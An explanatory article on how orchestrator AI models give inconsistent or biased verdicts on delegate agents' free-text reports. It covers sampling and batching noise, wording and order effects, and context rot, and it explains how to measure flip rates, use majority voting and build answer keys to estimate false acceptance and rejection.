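# Unpredictable verdicts: orchestrator models that judge free-text reports from delegate agents

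## How an orchestrator works and where its judgement enters

An orchestrator is an AI model that manages other AI agents. It receives a task from a person, splits it into parts, gives each part to a separate agent, reads their reports and decides what happens next. Most of what it reads is ordinary prose, which a model can interpret differently from one reading to the next. Anyone who builds or approves such a system needs to know at which steps the orchestrator interprets prose, because two otherwise identical runs can diverge at any of them.

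An orchestrator is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The model produces all its output, including its decisions, one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An agent is an LLM plus software that lets it act. The software provides tools such as web search and some form of memory, and it runs a loop in which the model proposes an action, the software carries it out and the result is added to the model's input. This input is called the context, and it has a maximum size. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguishes agents from automated pipelines. An agent chooses its next step as it goes, whereas a programmer fixes a pipeline's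 sequence of steps beforehand.

An orchestrator's delegates are the agents that work under it, which many sources call "subagents" or "workers". Each delegate has its own context, normally sees only its part of the task, and sends back a report, usually in free text (prose with no fixed fields). The orchestrator's verdict is its decision on a report: accept, reject, redo, reassign, merge or stop.

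Surveys from the second half of 2026 give a rough idea of how common such systems are, though they count agents or products rather than orchestrators. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports another survey in which the median enterprise ran three orchestration platforms at once.

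### One market report, step by step

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances asks for a report on whether to start selling coffee grinders in a neighbouring country. The orchestrator splits the request into market size, competitors, and electrical safety rules. To do this, it already has to interpret the request. The request may not say whether the grinders would be sold to households or to cafés, in which case the orchestrator decides, perhaps without mentioning that it did.

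The orchestrator then writes an assignment for each delegate. The delegate has to interpret it, and if the wording is loose, the delegate may report on a slightly different question.

The first delegate reports sales of "roughly 400,000 grinders a year, though the trade association may count spare parts". The second writes that its report "covers the main competitors", and the third that it "found no rules that would stand in the way of a launch". All three statements may be true, but they leave open whether the remark about spare parts is a minor caveat or a reason to distrust the figure, and which competitors the second delegate left out. They also don't show whether the third delegate read the safety rules and found them harmless, or found nothing because it searched in the wrong place.

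The orchestrator has to give a verdict on each report. It might accept the first two and send the third back with a request for sources, and on another run it might accept all three. Merging the reports takes more interpretation. If the first describes a growing market and the second mentions that two sellers withdrew last year, the orchestrator must decide whether these facts conflict. Stopping is also a verdict, because it means the orchestrator has judged the material good enough.

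A conventional program has no such latitude, because it always takes the same branch for the same value. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in its guide *Building multi-agent systems*. In the sample program, one agent writes code and a second agent, the verifier, tests it. The program then checks a single field, "passed". If it is true, the program returns the code. If it is false, the program adds the verifier's list of problems to the instructions and tries again, raising an error after three failed attempts.

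In this sample, a function still has to extract the value from the verifier's written reply, so the interpretation now happens when the field is filled in. If the third delegate had to state how many safety rules it examined, ordinary code could reject a zero, but it could not check whether the delegate had examined the right rules.

### Why the orchestrator's weaknesses reach every delegate

Reid and colleagues call this layout a centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates. All messages go from the orchestrator to a delegate or back, and only the orchestrator keeps track of the whole task. If it splits the task inconsistently, picks the wrong delegate or gets worse as the work grows complicated, the failure affects all the delegates and their combined output. The delegates are poorly placed to correct it because they generally do not see the full task. For example, the delegate on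 safety rules cannot detect that the orchestrator settled on cafés when the client meant households.

Language models have what Reid and colleagues call "spiky" capability. A model may solve expert coding problems and then fail at a basic web page. Skill at a hard task is much weaker evidence of skill at an easy one in an orchestrator than in a person, so a string of good verdicts on difficult reports is weak evidence that the orchestrator will judge the next simple one correctly. Agents are also poor at assessing each other's competence and credibility. An agent typically accepts a dubious figure that a human colleague might question, and uses it as a premise for its own work. The error can then spread through later steps, which engineers call a cascade.

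Ambiguous wording can do the same harm. In one of the report's scenarios, an agent that manages a power grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "now stable". The first agent means that the substation is no longer about to fail, though it is still fragile. The second takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

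The scenario is hypothetical, and the Gradient Institute published the report in July 2025, several model generations ago. Anthropic writes in its guide that more capable orchestrators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly evaluate delegates' work without a separate verifier. Better models probably do make fewer of these mistakes, but everything that follows still depends on one model's reading of the reports.

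### An early published design

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a working orchestrator system, the Research feature of the Claude assistant. A lead agent, the orchestrator, analyses the user's question, makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off the context past 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then creates delegates, typically three to five at a time, each of which runs its own searches and returns its findings. The lead agent uses these findings to decide whether it needs more research. If it does, it creates more delegates or changes its strategy. If not, it hands everything to a separate citation agent, which ties the claims to their sources. In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for each set of delegates to finish, so it could not correct a delegate partway through its work.

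This arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as delegates. Multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

The early versions misjudged basic things, and some created 50 delegates for a simple question. When the lead agent gave an assignment as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one delegate looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The engineers then required each assignment to include an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, and they gave the lead agent rules for how many delegates to use for a question. These instructions leave less room for misreading, but Anthropic reports that its agents still behaved differently from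 run to run even with identical prompts, which made it hard to find the causes of users' complaints.

### Four kinds of unpredictability

The most familiar complaint about these systems is that identical runs can produce different verdicts. An orchestrator's verdicts can surprise its owner in three other ways, and a test for one will often miss the others.

| Kind | Example | What brings it to light |
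|---|---|---|
| Different verdicts on the same input | The orchestrator accepts the safety report in one run and rejects it in the next, with every word of its input unchanged | Repeating the run |
| Different verdicts on equivalent inputs | It accepts "no rules stand in the way" and rejects "the rules present no obstacle" | Changing the wording, order or surrounding text while keeping the meaning |
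| Consistent bias | It accepts any report with a confident tone, right or wrong | Comparing verdicts with known right answers |
| Change after a model update | It rejects a report that the previous model accepted | Running stored reports through both models |

A consistently biased verdict is predictable only to someone who already knows about the bias. Anthropic's early research agents consistently chose content farms, websites built to rank high in search results, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Rerunning the same questions would not have exposed the bias, because the agents would have shown the same preference again. Human testers noticed the pattern, and the engineers added guidance on source quality to the prompts. The weaknesses in a "spiky" capability profile belong in the same category, because Reid and colleagues use "spiky" for strengths and weaknesses that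 persist from one attempt to the next.

In a live system, the first two kinds are mixed together. Delegates are also language models and seldom write the same report twice, so the orchestrator rarely receives an identical input. To separate the two kinds, an engineer has to store a report and feed it to the orchestrator again.

### Where run-to-run variation comes from

The plainest cause is deliberate. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. With a score z for each token and a setting T called the temperature, the probability of token i is

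p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come to about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so in more than a third of runs the agent does something other than its top choice. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that share to 13%, and raising it to 2 lifts it to 55%.

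The toy agent becomes an orchestrator giving a verdict if its four actions are "accept", "redo", "reassign" and "reject". A real orchestrator often writes out some reasoning first, so its runs can diverge well before the verdict.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time, but a hosted model often still gives different output for the same input. Computers round the numbers they add, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digit from a + (b + c). A provider's servers process each customer's request in a batch with others that the customer cannot see, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and every token after it may change too. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis according to which nearly all hosted models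 give varying output mainly because the load on the servers, and therefore the batch size, varies.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same text through a small open model, first alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. When they ran the text alone a second time, the top token never changed. All 62 changes occurred at steps where the two highest scores were within 0.05 of each other.

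At a rate of 0.19% per token, a 400-token answer would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one change if the steps were independent. Before the same researchers trained a small model to be more decisive, 53.8% of its answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two conditions. A changed token often alters only the phrasing, so these are not rates of changed verdicts. Verdicts should be most at risk when "accept" and "reject" score almost the same.

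### Wording, a filling context and new models

The best evidence on how the wording of instructions affects verdicts comes from studies of LLM judges, which are models that grade or compare text. An orchestrator acts as one whenever it reads a report. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists rewordings as slight as "Compare" against "Your task is to compare". In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers gave two small OpenAI models two sets of instructions with the same meaning, and the answer that a model preferred in most trials changed in 5 of 20 cases.

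Some of that could be ordinary run-to-run variation, given so few cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for such variation by measuring how often each of 25 judges agrees with itself when the request is unchanged. Rewording the request lowered agreement below this baseline on all four tasks, and on two the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for practical importance.

These experiments varied the request to the judge. An orchestrator's standing instructions usually stay the same while its delegates word their reports differently in every run, so the results apply to orchestrators only by analogy. The analogy is fair because a model receives its instructions and the reports as a single stream of text, and Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to phrasing, even to spelling, as a general weakness of LLM agents.

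The orchestrator's context also fills with assignments, reports and earlier verdicts as a run goes on, and information gets lost. Some never reaches the orchestrator, because a report is a summary; Anthropic compares repeated handoffs between agents to the game of telephone. Some disappears when the software cuts off an overlong context. The orchestrator may also give too little weight to what remains. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, followed four large open models through long searches and found that accuracy dropped sharply as the context grew. Long before it was full, the models gave up or offered wrong answers that they had described as uncertain in their reasoning. They did so even on questions they could usually solve, and more often when the context held many failed attempts. Telling them to keep searching hardly helped.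 An orchestrator with the same weakness would stop too early, or judge a report at step 30 differently from the same report at step 3.

Evidence is split on whether shortening the context helps. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks, holding the number of steps fixed while varying how much history the model could see. Success fell as the number of dependent steps rose, and it fell more steeply when the history was cut. But when Xia and colleagues summarised or trimmed the context, one model's average accuracy rose from 51.8% to as much as 60.4%. Mittal's models were mostly older or smaller, which may account for part of the gap, but a more likely explanation is what each method removed. Mittal's trimming removed working that the model still needed, while much of the text discarded in Xia and colleagues' searches recorded dead ends.

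Replacing the model can change the verdicts even if everything else stays the same. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year. Among that group, 55% found the new model as good or better; the other 45% saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the old model. The survey covers all kinds of AI applications, but only swaps that companies chose to make. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider can also update a model or its servers while the customer changes nothing. Reid and colleagues advise re-testing any agent after an update. An orchestrator also needs re-testing when only its delegates change, because their reports may then be written in a style it hasn't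 been tested on.

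## Testing whether the orchestrator repeats its verdicts

An engineer can test an orchestrator's consistency by giving it the same stored report many times and counting how often it returns each verdict. The test needs no answer key, because it only compares the orchestrator's verdicts with each other. For the same reason, it does not show whether the most common verdict is right.

### Freezing the reports

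The test uses real reports from earlier runs. With each report, the engineer stores everything else that was in the orchestrator's context when it gave its verdict, including its instructions, the assignment, the other reports and its own earlier verdicts, since any of these can affect the outcome. In the coffee-grinder example, one stored item would be the safety delegate's report and the rest of the orchestrator's context at that point. The delegates do not run again during the test, because they would write new reports.

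Verdicts vary most on doubtful reports, so the result depends heavily on which reports go into the set. A random sample of past reports shows how often verdicts change in normal use. A separate set of difficult reports is better for comparing two models or two sets of instructions, because easy reports may produce no changed verdicts.

The engineer submits each frozen input at least ten times, using the same model version, temperature and reasoning allowance as the live system. The engineer then varies the wording of the instructions, the order of the reports and the answer format, one at a time. Each variation also needs repeated runs, because a single changed verdict could be ordinary run-to-run variation.

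Caching can distort the count. A provider may store a reply and send it again when the same request arrives, which makes the model look steadier than it is. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested LLM judges with caching on, so it treats its measured rates of instability as lower bounds. It advises others to switch caching off where the provider allows. Adding a meaningless string to each request also works, but then the inputs are no longer quite identical.

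The other problem is reading the verdict. In a pilot with free-text verdicts, the software could not find a verdict in about 24% of one judge's replies. The judge had hit the length limit before reaching its conclusion, apparently because it was repeating itself. Ayyagari had given it an unusually small reasoning allowance, so the 24% is probably not typical. The failures almost disappeared once the judge had to use structured output, with a verdict field that allowed only "A", "B" or "tie". A test of an orchestrator should count an unreadable reply as a separate outcome, because the live system will also have to handle such replies.

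*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested candidate judges first for usable structured output, then for correct verdicts, and then for stable verdicts across different prompts. The researchers dropped the models and prompts that failed at each stage, which avoids hundreds of repeated runs of a judge that can't produce usable output.

### Calculating the flip rate

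The flip rate of one frozen report is

flip rate = 1 − (largest outcome count ÷ number of runs).

If the orchestrator accepts a report in seven runs out of ten, sends it back in two and rejects it in one, that report's flip rate is 30%, because three of the ten runs differ from the most common verdict. The orchestrator's flip rate is the average over all the frozen reports. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses this definition. Ayyagari also reports a "flip rate", but means the share of run pairs that disagree, which is a larger number. With two outcomes, if a of the R runs go one way, then a(R − a) of the R(R − 1)/2 pairs disagree.

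| Verdicts in ten runs | Flip rate | Run pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 8 to 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 7 to 3 | 30% | 47% |
| 5 to 5 | 50% | 56% |

Pair disagreement has a practical advantage over the flip rate because its average does not depend on the number of runs. If an orchestrator is equally likely to accept or reject a report, its true flip rate is 50%. In ten runs, however, chance usually makes one verdict more common than the other, so the measured flip rate averages only about 38%. Flip rates from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

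A few runs reveal little about how consistently the orchestrator judges any single report. Ayyagari notes that if five runs out of five agree, the true share of the other verdict could still be as high as roughly 45%, at 95% confidence. By the same formula, the upper limit is about 28% after ten unanimous runs and about 7% after fifty. The average share over many reports is much easier to estimate. Two runs on each of 500 reports give a better estimate of it than 100 runs on each of ten, because reports differ so much from one another.

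An orchestrator can also get a low flip rate by accepting nearly everything. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out that two raters who each choose the same label 95% of the time will agree in 90.5% of cases by chance. To correct for this, they use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8. If an orchestrator accepts 95% of reports in each of two runs, and the runs disagree on 5% of reports, chance would produce 9.5% disagreement, so alpha is only about 0.47 even though the runs agree 95% of the time.

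### How often judges change their verdicts

Most of the evidence comes from LLM judges comparing or grading chatbot text, so applying it to working orchestrators is an inference. An orchestrator usually has a longer context and more verdicts to choose from, and many of its decisions are probably easier than picking the better of two good answers.

Ayyagari ran four judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, at temperature zero on one cloud platform. Each judge compared answers from ten chatbots with a fixed reference answer and named the better one or declared a tie. Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, gave 5,000 comparisons, and each judge ran each one ten times on identical text. Two runs of the same comparison disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.94% for Gemini and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the figure for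 Sonnet 4.5 was 9.71%. If the ten verdicts on a comparison never split more than two ways, that means a flip rate of about 5% to 9%, where a flip is a verdict that differs from the judge's most common one for that comparison.

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, about 40% of run pairs disagreed. For the other judges, the figure was 34% to 40% on the comparisons where their verdicts varied. Almost all the difference between judges was in how many comparisons got varying verdicts. If orchestrators behave the same way, a fairly small group of reports causes nearly all the changed verdicts, and repeated runs will identify those reports. The gap between Haiku and Sonnet is less certain, since the provider may have cached one model's replies more often than the other's.

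The rankings were much steadier than the single verdicts. When Ayyagari combined each judge's verdicts into a ranking of the ten chatbots, each judge put the same chatbot first in all ten of its runs, and no chatbot went from beating the reference to losing to it. Gemini's top five never changed. Only closely matched chatbots changed places, although with Sonnet 4.5 this changed the top three in more than half of the run pairs. An orchestrator gets little protection from this averaging because it acts on each verdict separately. If it wrongly sends one report back, a delegate repeats the work even if the average over 500 reports is steady.

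*The Coin Flip Judge?* found more variation, under conditions chosen to bring it out. Two older small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The pairs were deliberately close in quality. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Eight pairs per judge had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie. The order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so some flips are order effects. At temperature zero, with ten runs per pair, the means fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

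Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three open-weight models on a task that looks more like an orchestrator's work. The models read an article and a summary and decided whether the summary was factually consistent with the article. Over three runs, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When the models chose between two chatbot conversations instead, alpha dropped to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of those cases.

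So verdicts seem steadier when the judge can check a text against a source than when it must choose the better of two texts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports flip rates below 5% on knowledge questions and up to 39% on coding, but this is weak support because it used only about three questions per subject. An orchestrator that checks whether a cited regulation contains a given limit should repeat its verdicts more often than one that judges whether a report is good enough.

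None of these judges is among today's strongest models, so the exact rates will have changed. The rates also differ greatly between judges and between pairs of texts, which is a good reason for a team to measure its own orchestrator instead of relying on published rates.

### Changing the wording, the order and the format

Rewording the instructions can change how stable the verdicts are as well as which verdict is most common. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, switching to an equivalent set of instructions changed a question's flip rate by an average of 13.4 percentage points. The second version, which included step-by-step instructions, generally made the judges less consistent.

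To measure the effect of rewording, an engineer should compare acceptance rates across many runs, since two single verdicts can differ by chance. Suppose an orchestrator accepts a report in 90% of runs under the original wording and 60% under the new one. Two runs, one from each version, will disagree 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). But two runs under the original wording already disagree 18% of the time, and two under the new wording 48%, which averages 33%. Only the remaining 9 points come from the rewording. In general, this extra disagreement is the square of the difference between the acceptance rates, here 0.3², so the effect is much easier to see in the acceptance rates than in pairs of verdicts.

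An orchestrator often reads several reports at once, and their order may depend only on which delegate finished first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models for order effects. For each of 650 questions, the judge compared every pair of six answers twice, once in each order. A consistent judge would choose the same answer both times. The answers came from six models of very different ability in an easy set and from a single model in a hard set.

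Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, changed its verdict on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones when the order of the pair was reversed. GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3% and 43.6%. Feng and colleagues ran each order only once at the default temperature, so these figures include ordinary run-to-run variation. In a smaller trial with people, verdicts differed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, but different people judged the two orders, so these figures also include disagreement between individuals.

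Feng and colleagues suspected that the models changed their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. When they had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. This supports their explanation, although most of the inconsistency remained. The equivalent for an orchestrator is to set its acceptance criteria before any report comes back.

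The answer format also matters. Feng and colleagues had judges score answers separately and also choose between them directly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two methods matched on 68.5% of easy pairs and 32.5% of hard ones. Some of the mismatches may occur because a judge can give two answers the same score but prefer one in a direct comparison.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looks inside five open-weight models for the reason their verdicts change with the answer format. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced which internal components influenced each answer. Both formats relied on a shared group of components in the middle and later layers, while separate components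 near the end turned the result into a rating or a yes or no. Disabling the shared group ruined the models' judgements, but in four of the five models it damaged factual knowledge less than disabling the same number of random components did.

On this account, a model can make the same internal assessment but give a different verdict because the last stage handles the formats differently. The boy in the lake is an imperfect example, since 3 is the middle of the scale and does not clearly contradict "No". A team has to decide which scores count as acceptance and then test the orchestrator in exactly the format it will use, because a good result with scores from 1 to 5 does not guarantee a good result with "accept" and "redo".

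Results on reasoning before the verdict are mixed. Feng and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more consistent when they raised its reasoning setting from low to high. Haldar and Hockenmaier saw no gain in reliability from prompting their judges to reason step by step. Feng's team changed a setting the model was trained with, whereas step-by-step prompting only adds an instruction. Ayyagari did not vary the reasoning allowance, but expects that more reasoning could help by correcting a hasty verdict or hurt by giving two runs more points at which to diverge. A team that changes the reasoning setting should therefore repeat the test.

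### Voting over repeated runs

The obvious remedy for a varying verdict is to ask several times and take the majority. Suppose the orchestrator accepts a certain report in 86% of runs, so its flip rate is 14%. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. If p is the probability of the usual verdict and the runs are independent, a majority of three gives that verdict with probability

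p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is 94.7% for p = 0.86. For a majority of five, the formula is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²,

or 97.8%. The benefit is larger over a whole task. If an orchestrator has to judge twenty such reports, all twenty single verdicts come out the usual way in only about 5% of tasks.

| Runs behind each verdict | One verdict is the usual one | All twenty are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 5% |
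| 3 | 94.7% | 33% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 64% |

When taking the majority of three runs, the software can skip the third if the first two agree, because the third run cannot change the result. In this example, it would need a third run 24% of the time, for an average of 2.24 runs per verdict. When there are more than two possible verdicts, three runs can give three different answers, so the system needs a rule for that case. One reasonable rule is to send the report to a person, since a report that gets three different verdicts is probably worth checking.

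Voting helps less in practice than the table implies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, close to the example above, but reaching 90% took three runs and reaching 95% took eleven. The gains were smaller because the average combines easy and hard cases. About half of the pairs had a mean flip rate of 2.9%, and the other half 23.6%. Applying the formula to each half separately gives about 93% for a majority of three, already below the 94.7% given above, and variation within each half lowers it further. One run was enough to reach 90% on the easy pairs, while the hard pairs needed 15 and did not reach 95% even with 50. Extra runs add little on clear reports, so it makes sense to save them for reports on which the first two runs disagree.

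Voting can also make verdicts slightly more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared their judges' verdicts on summaries with human labels, using a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries. Taking the majority verdict from three runs raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. Setting the temperature to zero, which switches off random sampling, made the verdicts repeatable but 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than those of an average single run.

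The improvement is small because voting removes noise but leaves bias in place. A majority vote converges on whatever verdict the model gives most often. If the report in the example is wrong and the orchestrator accepts it in 86% of runs because of its confident tone, a majority of three accepts it 94.7% of the time. Voting helps only with reports that the model judges correctly more often than not, and a flip rate does not identify those reports. Voting among different models or agents raises other issues because they may or may not share the same bias.

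### Evidence from systems of several agents

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring whether an orchestrator repeats its verdicts. In Han's system, several agents analyse a financial case and pass reports along a chain to a final agent, the Decider, which reads only reports and gives the verdict. The 32 cases covered credit applications, trades, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing. With a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, at its default temperature and five runs per case, the average flip rate was 8.8% when a single agent handled each case and 20.6% with ten agents. At temperature zero, both versions repeated every verdict.

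The other agents wrote new reports in every run, so the Decider did not receive identical inputs. The 20.6% therefore describes the whole system, and the Decider's own share of it is unknown. Adding agents also lengthened the context and changed the layout, either of which could have affected the result.

Han also found a case where a low flip rate was misleading. With forty agents the flip rate fell to 12.5%, but the system usually escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, whereas a single agent had cleared some and escalated others. Anyone who looked only at the flip rate would have preferred forty agents to ten. A test report should therefore show how often the orchestrator gives each verdict, next to the flip rate.

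Larger hosted models were far steadier on the same 32 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero departed from its usual verdict in 1 of 320 runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5, at its default settings, in 1 of 960. In that run, Opus 5 cited a single delinquency and referred a credit application for review, though it approved the same application in every other run. Han presents these results as evidence that the models can vary, not as estimates of how often they do. Still, they suggest that strong models rarely change their verdicts on clear cases. Opus 5 also rejects requests to set the temperature to zero, so its users cannot turn off sampling.

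*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) reports that over 116 runs on one computer incident, the quality scores of an orchestrated system's recommendations did not vary at all, while a single agent's varied slightly. But two different recommendations can earn the same score, so constant scores don't show that the system repeated its verdicts. The test also covered only one incident, so it doesn't show whether the scores would stay constant on harder ones.

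*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) followed six models and found that the choice of which agent to call became less predictable over the first six planning steps. The researchers pooled the choices of all the models, so part of the spread may be disagreement between models. The result fits the general pattern of decisions becoming less predictable as the context fills, but it concerns how orchestrators assign work, not how they judge reports.

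None of these experiments saved the reports and submitted them to the orchestrator again unchanged. A team that does so will learn more about its own system than it could from the published figures, and can reuse the saved reports whenever the model changes. Han ran the 32 cases through four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release reproduced all the original verdicts, but agreement then fell to 90.6%. Every changed verdict was more cautious than the original, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases changed their verdicts on different cases, so a bank could not have used the overall rate to identify which decisions to review.

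A frozen set of reports goes out of date when the delegates change. Li (2026) points out in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that a score on fixed outputs depends only on the judge and those outputs, so it cannot reflect errors the judge makes on a new agent's work. The team therefore has to add new reports to the set after each delegate upgrade.

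## Testing whether the orchestrator's verdicts are right

An orchestrator can have a flip rate of zero and still be wrong, because it may accept the same bad report in every run. To catch such errors, an engineer needs an answer key, which is a set of stored reports whose underlying work someone has checked without relying on the report. The engineer compares the orchestrator's verdicts with the key and counts false acceptances (wrong work accepted) separately from false rejections (correct work rejected).

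### Building the answer key

The correct verdicts must come from the work itself. For a customer-service task, someone checks the database for the refund. For the safety report on coffee grinders, an expert in the field reads the rules. A delegate can describe sound work badly or report a failure honestly, so it helps to label the work and the report's accuracy separately for each item. False acceptance and false rejection depend on the label for the work.

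Counting errors also requires grouping the orchestrator's verdicts. Accepting, merging and stopping all treat the work as good enough, so they count as acceptance, while verdicts to reject, redo or reassign the work count as rejection. Sending correct work back for more sources is therefore a false rejection, although it wastes less than discarding the work. Escalations to a person need their own column.

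Human labels are slow to produce and imperfect. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 2,458 items, each pairing an agent's research report or coding run with one requirement. The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work, or 12 minutes an item. Two groups labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, then settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The researchers had already dropped about 6% of the requirements as impossible to label reliably, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached, but a live orchestrator has to give a verdict on those too.

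Wrong reports are usually scarce. If delegates err on 5% of tasks, a random sample of 200 reports contains about ten wrong ones. An engineer can collect more by setting harder tasks, using a weaker delegate or planting errors in correct work.

Planted errors can make a judge look better than it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply had no way to detect them. A mid-sized model given only that text still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean runs just as often. The remedy is to test each faulty run alongside the clean run it came from and subtract the clean runs' flag rate from the faulty runs' rate. When the same model had to check every step of the run, it flagged all of these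 faults and none of 100 clean runs. Natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the results should list them separately.

### A worked example with 200 reports

Suppose the key holds 200 reports, 40 of them on wrong work, and the orchestrator gives these verdicts:

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong work | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Right work | 144 | 16 | 160 |

The false acceptance rate is 8 ÷ 40, or 20%, and the false rejection rate is 16 ÷ 160, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is a rough estimate because it rests on only 40 wrong reports, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 10% to 35%. With 160 wrong reports, the same rate would have an interval of about 15% to 27%. Even if the orchestrator had caught all 40 wrong reports, its true false acceptance rate could still be about 7%.

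Combining everything into one accuracy figure, here 88%, can be misleading. In a live system where delegates err on 5% of tasks, an orchestrator that accepts every report without reading it is right 95% of the time, whereas the orchestrator in the example would be right only 89.5% of the time.

The figure that an owner usually cares about is the share of accepted work that is wrong. If delegates err on a share e of tasks, the false acceptance rate is a and the false rejection rate is r, that share is

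e·a ÷ [e·a + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

At e = 5%, this gives 0.010 ÷ 0.865, or 1.2%. At e = 30%, it gives 0.060 ÷ 0.690, or 8.7%.

| Delegates' error rate | Reports accepted | Accepted work that is wrong | Rejected work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.5% | 1.2% | 70% |
| 20% (as in the test set) | 76% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 30% | 69% | 8.7% | 23% |

The same orchestrator lets through about seven times as much bad work when its delegates get worse, even though its own error rates have not changed. With good delegates, the main problem is wrongful rejection, because seven in ten rejections are of correct work. Given the interval for false acceptance, the 8.7% could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%.

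In a live system nobody knows the delegates' error rate, but the acceptance rate gives an estimate of it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

share of work that is right = (acceptance rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − r).

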